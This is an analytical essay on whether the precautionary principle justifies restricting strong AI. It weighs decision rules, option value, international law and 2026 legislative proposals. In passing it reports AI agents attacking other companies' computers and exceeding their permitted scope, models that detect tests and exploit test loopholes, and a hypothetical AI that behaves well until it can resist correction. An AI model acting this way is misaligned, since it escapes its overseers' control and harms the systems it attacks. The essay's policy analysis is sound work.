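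A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which has dangers of its own. Longer trials protect patients from the side effects of new drugs, but some people die while they wait. Even spending money on regulation may be dangerous, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that one person dies for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs. A proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six, and at the most pessimistic rate of one death per $7 million, the expense would have caused nearly 30 deaths a year.

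The same reasoning applies to strong AI. The machine might kill people, and a ban might deprive others of a medicine it would have discovered, so the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both building the machine and banning it. Sunstein thinks people overlook such conflicts because they consider only some of a decision's effects.

Defenders of precaution reply that he is attacking a rule hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Steel has turned this reply into a two-part requirement of proportionality. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

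Suppose a government prohibits anything that has a plausible chance of killing a million people. This rule prohibits strong AI, but it also prohibits banning strong AI, since a ban might delay a medicine that would save a million lives. The rule is therefore inconsistent. The government could limit the rule to threats of human extinction. The ban would then be acceptable unless someone described a plausible way for it to cause extinction. In that case, the government could require stronger evidence before applying the rule, or choose a milder precaution.

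Steel's requirement removes the contradiction that Sunstein found. People still have to argue about which catastrophes are plausible, but that is a more useful argument.

In a more technical objection, the philosopher Martin Peterson claims to have proved that every serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice when used as a rule for choosing between actions. Defenders answered that his proof assumes a complete list of outcomes and some knowledge of how likely they are, which people lack in the cases that call for precaution. A later paper, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, weakens that answer by extending his results to deep uncertainty and to values that people can't compare. The objection is serious for anybody who wants an automatic rule, but it has less force against the Rio text, which rules out an excuse for delay and doesn't select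 an action.

### Opposite catastrophes

Manson raised the problem of plausibility by considering an extreme version of the precautionary principle, which he called the catastrophe principle. It requires people to take precautions if an activity could, for all anyone knows, have catastrophic effects. Manson objected that someone can always imagine the precaution ending in catastrophe too. Forgoing strong AI might keep it from wiping out humanity, but humanity might then die in a plague that only strong AI could have stopped. His objection resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. God might punish people who believe only to be safe, which would make believing as risky as not believing.

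Defenders of precaution generally respond that a threat has to be credible. But they can't define "credible" by a probability, because they want to use the principle when nobody knows the probability. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) offers a way to judge such threats. He was writing about nanotechnology at a time when critics feared self-replicating machines and enthusiasts hoped to revive frozen bodies.

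Hansson calls an argument a mere possibility argument if it draws a conclusion about what to do from the bare fact that an action could have a certain result. Such arguments are sometimes good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. The visitor has no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down, because he would lose nothing by doing so. In most decisions, though, there are reasons on both sides. People can also invent an unlimited number of possibilities, since almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

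He proposes two tests:

- **Alternative effects.** Could the same action have an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important? Someone who fears brain implants that control people's behaviour must also consider implants that restore movement to disabled people.
- **Alternative causes.** Is the result just as plausible without the action? Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but almost any useful new technology might do that.

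To see how the tests work, suppose someone warns that a new seven-stringed violin might produce a sound that leaves everyone who hears it unable to sleep, until humanity dies of exhaustion. The sound might instead cure insomnia, and nobody has given a reason to think this less likely. A new flute, or an old violin in a new concert hall, might also produce the deadly sound. The warning fails both tests, so the violin maker can ignore it.

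Merely saying that strong AI could cause human extinction doesn't do much better on the test of alternative effects, because strong AI could also prevent extinction. To pass the test, people worried about extinction have to explain how AI would cause it and why that is more plausible than AI preventing it. They can point out that companies are building agents to pursue goals, that some agents have attacked other companies' computers to complete a task, and that developers can't yet reliably prevent this. Strong AI could prevent extinction only if there were a threat that would otherwise kill everyone and that nothing else could stop in time. Sceptics can fairly reply that AI causing extinction also requires several further steps, as Carlsmith's calculation shows. But both sides are then arguing about mechanisms and evidence rather than mere possibility.

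The case for precaution against strong AI does better on the test of alternative causes. Humanity could die out in many other ways, but people can lose control of a superior machine only if someone builds one. The vaguer worry that terrorists might use strong AI is weaker. Hansson observes in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that terrorists might find a use for any new device, so this worry needs more detail before it counts against strong AI in particular.

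The same test applies to hoped-for benefits. Enthusiasts promised that nanotechnology would provide cheap fresh water from the sea, but Hansson replied that biotechnology might do so instead. The prospect was therefore a reason to support research in general, not nanotechnology in particular. Likewise, the possibility of a cure for cancer is a reason to support strong AI in particular only if narrower AI and ordinary laboratories are less likely to find one.

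Hansson also lists signs that an uncertain danger is serious: it is new, it has no limits in space or time, and it interferes with complex systems that are in balance. Strong AI would show all of these signs, since copies of a program can spread around the world and a loss of control could be permanent. These signs help people decide what to examine closely, but they can't be converted into a probability.

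Scientists can sometimes determine whether a feared danger is real. In 1969 there was a scare about polywater, a supposed form of water that would convert all ordinary water into itself and end life on Earth. Its properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it didn't exist. They could do so because they understood water very well, but they don't yet understand strong AI well enough to confirm or dismiss its danger in this way.

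### Should a government restrict or permit?

Suppose a government considers the danger credible and must decide whether to restrict the development of strong AI. A restriction costs 1 unit, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and the restriction halves the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is *p* without a restriction, the expected losses are:

permit: 1,000*p*

restrict: 1 + 500*p*

The expected losses with and without the restriction are equal when 500*p* = 1, or *p* = 0.2%. Above that, the government should restrict. The sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% is below this threshold, with an expected loss of 1.2 units without the restriction and 1.6 with it. The concerned forecasters' estimate of 20% is above it, with an expected loss of 200 units without the restriction and 101 with it.

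A government that distrusts all probabilities can compare the possible outcomes instead. The restriction may or may not work, so there are three situations, and the table gives the loss in each.

| | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous, and a restriction would work | AI is dangerous, and a restriction would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrict | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |

Philosophers often express precaution as the worst-case rule, or maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 if the government permits development and 1,001 if it restricts it. The rule therefore favours permitting, because a government that restricts might suffer the catastrophe as well as the loss from the restriction. If the restriction were certain to work, the last column would disappear and the rule would strongly favour restricting,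 since the worst loss would be 1 rather than 1,000.

The least-regret rule, or minimax regret, leads to a different answer. Regret is the loss people suffer minus the smallest loss they could have had in the same situation.

| | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous, and a restriction would work | AI is dangerous, and a restriction would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after permitting | 0 | 999 | 0 |
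| Regret after restricting | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The greatest possible regret is 999 for permitting and only 1 for restricting, so the government restricts.

The two rules also conflict in Hansson's hypothetical example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. A chemical might save the lake, or might be useless or unnecessary, and it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The worst-case rule favours leaving the lake alone, since the worst outcome is a dead lake with a harmful chemical in it. The least-regret rule favours treatment. Hansson considers the worst-case rule the properly cautious one, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer least regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. For strong AI, least regret looks more sensible on these figures, because it would be strange to give up a chance of avoiding a loss of 1,000 just to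 make the worst case one unit better.

But both rules ignore probability. They would lead to the same decisions even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, and a government that followed the least-regret rule would ban even something as harmless as the violin. The rules are reasonable only after people have excluded fanciful threats, and perhaps only in special circumstances.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to describe those circumstances for the worst-case rule. He adapted four conditions from the work of John Rawls:

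- People can't know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. Mirror bacteria also fit the conditions well, because people would lose little by never making them. Strong AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and it arguably meets the ones about probability and realism. The condition about gains is the most doubtful, because many people care a great deal about what strong AI might achieve, especially if they are ill.

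One defence is that some losses are so terrible that no gain could make up for them, so the size of the benefits doesn't matter. This is persuasive if caution secures human survival, but a restriction that only halves the danger doesn't secure it. Gardiner's conditions therefore don't support such a restriction, though they would support one that was almost certain to work, at least for people who accept the defence.

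Gardiner presents his rule as the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than his single rule does.

### When the restriction is dangerous too

A restriction can waste money, but it might also cause a catastrophe, which the calculation so far leaves out. For example, people could lose a cure that they turn out to need desperately, or careful developers could fall behind a rival who takes fewer precautions.

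Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe that the restriction adds. The expected loss from restricting is 1 + 500*p* + 1,000*r*, so restricting is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 0.2% + 2*r*. The added risk counts double because the restriction removes only half of the original danger.

| Chance of catastrophe added by restricting | Restricting is worthwhile if the original risk is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
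| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 20.2% |

In the last row, even the typical concerned forecaster should oppose the restriction.

The least-regret rule also gives a different answer, but for a much worse reason. In the new situation, where restricting causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, permitting leads to no loss and restricting leads to a loss of 1,001. The greatest possible regret is now 1,001 from restricting and 999 from permitting, so the government permits development. It would do so even if the new situation had a one in a trillion chance of occurring. This illustrates Manson's objection that anyone can reverse the decision by imagining one more catastrophe. Such a remote possibility would make almost no difference to an expected value calculation.

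Under Hansson's tests, the two dangers of restriction seem to deserve different weights. A lost cure would cause an existential catastrophe only if humanity faced a disease that could destroy it and only strong AI could find the cure in time. This is possible, but nobody has shown that narrower AI could not help. Many people die of ordinary diseases every year, and deaths that strong AI could have prevented would be a real loss, but they belong among the restriction's drawbacks rather than its existential risks.

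The careless rival is a more specific threat. If a restriction binds only the most careful developers, it may well increase the chance that someone careless builds strong AI first. This effect depends on how many developers the restriction covers, so a well-designed restriction can reduce *r*. It also depends on how much more careful the leading companies are than their rivals. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents suggest that the difference may be smaller than those companies want to believe.

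### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a legal duty to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI, even though no treaty mentions it.

Their argument begins with the Rio Declaration, under which states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action against threats of serious or irreversible harm. Extinction is plainly both serious and irreversible, and many AI experts consider it possible, so the same rule applies. Vanuatu's ambassador made a similar point in climate negotiations in 1991, saying "The proof, we fear, will kill us" on behalf of small islands that were being told to wait for conclusive evidence.

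The Rio text is about the environment, so the case for applying precaution to strong AI depends on showing that the principle applies more widely. Support comes from treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and from a trade agreement that allows provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient. A 2011 opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea also linked precaution to states' general duty to take proper care, which applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The case also links this duty to the right to life, which binds all states. Existing human rights courts can hear complaints about violations of that right.

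Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that several authorities weigh against their case for a duty. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, precaution applied only to the environment. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues would like AI developers to bear that burden but concede that the idea lacks enough international support. Their case is therefore a serious proposal for how courts should extend the law, and few governments would regard the duty as settled law.

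The claim that precaution permits states to act is easier to defend than the claim that it requires them to. European courts have allowed restrictions on products when studies of the danger were inconclusive. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal body ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A state that restricted AI could cite these decisions if its trading partners filed a complaint. Even if precaution did require states to act, they would still have to decide most of what to do, because the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures without naming any.

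### The cost of precaution

Opponents of precaution say its costs are much larger than its supporters admit. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made this case in 2019 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Druzin and colleagues quote their warning that policymakers who apply the principle to AI "will limit innovation and discourage adoption", at the expense of economic growth and social progress. Castro and McLaughlin accepted some regulation but objected to barriers that result from exaggerated fears, or from a failure to see that existing or more targeted rules would be enough. The legal scholar John McGinnis adds that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about the existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more.

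The cost of a restriction matters a great deal. In the example above, restricting is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe exceeds the cost divided by 500. If the cost rises from 1 unit to 10, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 2%, and at a cost of 100 it reaches 20%. Castro and McLaughlin's argument is therefore strong against sweeping restrictions but weak against those with low costs. McGinnis compares how certain the benefits and harms are, but not how large they are. His advice to wait also assumes that the knowledge will arrive while people can still use it, which the Collingridge dilemma puts in doubt.

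McGinnis cites Sunstein in support, but Sunstein favors precaution against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for such risks, recommending a large margin of safety and the cheapest measures that would provide it.

A better argument for the think tank's side, from Hansson's work, is that precautions often outlast the reasons for them. In the early 1980s many countries barred men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but in 2020 many countries still had one. If governments write rules about strong AI before anyone has a design, the rules will probably contain mistakes, some of which could last for decades.

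The economist Alan Randall argues that a good precaution should also produce evidence about the threat and whether the remedy works. A requirement to test AI systems and publish the results would produce such evidence, and regulators could relax it if the results were reassuring. A ban on building strong AI would give more protection if the danger is real, but regulators would learn much less about whether they still needed it.

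## Should governments act before there is evidence of the danger?

Governments that restrict AI before they have good evidence of its risks may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people vulnerable to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

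### The value of keeping options open

A similar dilemma arises when someone wants to build on wild land. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out that nobody can restore the land afterwards, but an owner who waits can still build later, when people know more about what the land is worth. Waiting therefore has a benefit that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out, which is the chance to decide later with better knowledge. Economists call this benefit option value.

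Suppose that strong AI is worth 100 units if it is safe and costs 1,000 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. The expected value of building it immediately is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

so a government that had to decide once and for all should allow it. Now suppose that the government can wait ten years. The delay cuts the benefit of a safe machine to 90 units, but researchers may find out in the meantime that the machine is dangerous, in which case nobody builds it. The table assumes that they never mistake a safe machine for a dangerous one.

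| Chance that researchers would detect a danger | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35.5 |
| 19% | 45 |
| 50% | 60.5 |
| 100% | 85.5 |

Waiting is better if researchers have more than a 19% chance of detecting a danger. If they would learn nothing, people would lose ten years of benefits and the machine would be just as dangerous.

A ban that also stopped research might be worse than no delay. LeCun thinks engineers make machines safe by building and improving them, which implies that they would learn little during a complete halt. They could instead keep building weaker systems and learning from them, while holding back any machine that might do irreversible harm.

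Restrictions can be hard to reverse as well. Robert Pindyck, another economist, made this point about environmental policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which favours acting early, but a country that builds the wrong power stations can't get its money back, which favours waiting. In AI, a licensing system might drive small companies out of business, and abolishing it later wouldn't bring them back. Option value favours early action when the harm would be permanent and the restriction is easy to lift, and delay when the reverse is true.

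Some early measures do little except keep options open. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. If AI proved harmless, the developers would have lost little by keeping that ability.

### Four answers to the dilemma

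Four common answers differ in what someone has to show, and who has to show it.

| Answer | What someone has to show | Who has to show it | What happens until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for harm | AI has caused serious harm | Victims, investigators or regulators | Development continues |
| Build resilience | A defence is worth having whatever AI turns out to do | Whoever proposes the defence | Development continues |
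| Agree on triggers | A model has reached a specified test result | Developers and independent evaluators | Development continues |
| Prohibit | The machine will be safe | Whoever wants to build it | Nobody builds it |

### Waiting for harm

People write better rules for faults they have seen. OpenAI could write its test for agents that exceed their permitted scope because its own agents had already done so. Nobody in 2017 would have known what to put in such a test.

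However, nobody could write better rules after human extinction, so waiting is sensible only if smaller harms come first and governments respond to them in time. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one such harm. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but the incident must occur outside structured testing and involve a system its developer offers to others. Broadband Breakfast reports that the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

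Laws also take time to work after they pass. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, another American proposal, would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of task that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, to 32 times its present length.

One reason to wait is that officials act faster than legislatures in an emergency. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. However, officials can use emergency powers only against a danger they have noticed.

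### Defences that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for many kinds of trouble without relying on one forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades while people stay in control. They recommend that governments prioritize reducing uncertainty and deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them.

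One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords. A language model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a criminal. Improving email filters and web browsers therefore makes more sense, and it also stops criminals who don't use AI. Critical infrastructure is similar. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the congressman Josh Gottheimer wants the US cybersecurity agency to have enough staff to help defend water systems, hospitals and electric grids. Human hackers already attack these, so even someone who expects no danger from AI can support the spending.

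Resilience is less convincing as a defence against extinction, because humanity could not recover from it. Better filters and more staff might also achieve little against a machine that found weaknesses faster than people could repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they warn that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

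Their later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), leaves more room for the possibility that they are wrong. They still argue that resilience is the most neglected defence and must become central, but they want a broad set of defences, including alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, to give people early warning if it begins to improve itself. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced.

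Resilience is worth paying for under almost any estimate of the risk, but it isn't enough on its own if the risk is large. Similarly, a town should clear its drains whatever size of flood it expects, but it also needs a wall if it expects large ones.

### Agreeing in advance on what counts as an alarm

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if a warning sign appears. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky argued for "if-then commitments" of this kind. A company might promise, for example, that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company will not release it without safeguards that reliably block such help.

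Sceptics can accept a commitment like this because they don't expect to pay for it. Suppose the agreed response costs $10 billion and the warning sign is the leading crux from the adversarial collaboration, a finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance, so they would put the expected cost at $100 million. The median concerned participant gave it 25%, which makes the expected cost $2.5 billion, but that person also thinks the response is more likely to be necessary.

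In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, even though nobody had shown that they would.

These commitments are useful only if the tests reveal a danger in time. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of those 10 and passes every safe model. Then 92 models pass, and 2 of them, about 2%, are dangerous. If models learn to behave well during tests, and the test catches only 3 of the 10, then 97 models pass, and 7 of them, about 7%, are dangerous.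 The results look better because more models pass, even though just as many models are dangerous.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's abilities are a source of risk, not a measure of it. The damage from a model that is good at hacking, for example, also depends on who uses it and what they attack. The paper suggests that developers estimate the likelihood and severity of each path from a model's abilities to actual harm, that independent experts audit the estimates, and that regulators compare them with limits they set in advance. These estimates would be more informative than a test score, but they would often depend on the kind of probability that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unreliable.

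Regulators can make a warning system more sensitive by setting its threshold well below the level of danger they fear, treating inconclusive results as warnings, and watching how models behave in real work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. These precautions should work fairly well if AI develops gradually, but less well if a new architecture is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test.

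### Prohibition until someone shows safety

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories, who include Yoshua Bengio, would lift the ban only with broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop much earlier. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and that people would have no chance to learn from the first failure. They propose an international treaty to halt progress towards it. Because nobody knows how much computing power would be enough to build one, they suggest setting the limit very low, so that nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips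 of 2024 without international monitoring.

It is hard to see how anyone could meet the condition for lifting such a ban. Researchers can't fully test a superintelligence without building one, which the ban forbids. A ban that its supporters meant to be temporary could therefore last forever.

Supporters can answer that nobody would have to show that every possible design is safe. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, compares AI with medicines, which drug companies must test in clinical trials under government rules. Regulators judge a medicine only after a company has invented it and applied for approval. Similarly, people who wanted to build a superintelligence would first have to present a design, which others could examine on paper and in weaker versions.

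But clinical trials begin with a few volunteers, so a dangerous medicine harms few people before doctors notice. Nobody knows whether a small trial of superintelligence is possible. If weaker versions behaved differently from the full machine, engineers would need a theory that predicted what the full machine would do. Touzet and colleagues studied five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They think today's AI models are too opaque for strong guarantees, and call for research into systems whose safety people can verify. Developers therefore probably couldn't meet the condition with present methods, but they might with a design they understood much better.

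For now, the outcome of the debate over whether governments should act depends largely on which side bears the burden of proof. As long as AI researchers have no consensus on whether superintelligence would be safe or catastrophic, the side that has to show a consensus will lose.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence. The bill's definition includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", so it would also apply to strong AI. Option value is a reason not to make the ban permanent, since a ban with a condition for lifting it would give the same protection now and let people use better knowledge later.

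Amodei rejects even a pause, which Common Dreams quotes him as calling "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His position puts the burden of proof on those who doubt him and lets Anthropic judge whether they have met it.

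### How laws deal with ignorance

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Nobody was known to have built such a model. The bill used the scale of a model's training, rather than evidence of danger, to decide which models to regulate. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure that it could shut the model down. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An early version required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators later weakened this to "reasonable care", which meant a developer would have had to show that it had been careful rather than that the model was safe.

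Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous. This objection had merit. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less computation to train than the bill's threshold, so the bill would have missed them. Regulators could not have changed the threshold until 2027.

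The European Union's AI Act also relies on the amount of computation, but the European Commission needs evidence to demand new safeguards. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Unless the developer shows that its model is an exception, it has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate such models itself and to restrict their sale. It can require a developer to reduce a particular risk only if its evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern".

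Many newer rules require a company to show only that it has a plan. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks. However, a company can follow its framework even if the framework is bad. The FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, partly addresses this problem. According to the newsletter article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, auditors would check whether large developers follow their own frameworks, and licensed organisations would judge whether the frameworks of the very largest developers are good enough. The article warns that if few organisations qualify to do this, the effect could be the same as a ban.

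Proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 place the burden of proof differently. Hashim and colleagues explain that under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, still a draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would test them inside the companies. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The draft's emergency power to stop a model has a stricter trigger, a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

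The FRONTIER Act puts more of the burden on the government. WLRN reports that the July version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which could give officials evidence earlier.

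Anthropic's draft bill sets a more specific standard. The government would have to convince a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, CNA reports. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

Requiring a risk to be "imminent" before governments intervene protects developers from officials who act on speculation, but it suits familiar dangers better than unfamiliar ones. An engineer can see from the cracks in a bridge that it is about to collapse. But if an AI behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, nobody could show beforehand that the danger was imminent.

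Deadlines can shift the burden too. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review powerful models before release, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. But if the agency did not finish within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk. The MONITOR Act would make developers wait until they had approval. The difference would matter most for a model with a new architecture, which reviewers might need much longer than 60 days to understand.
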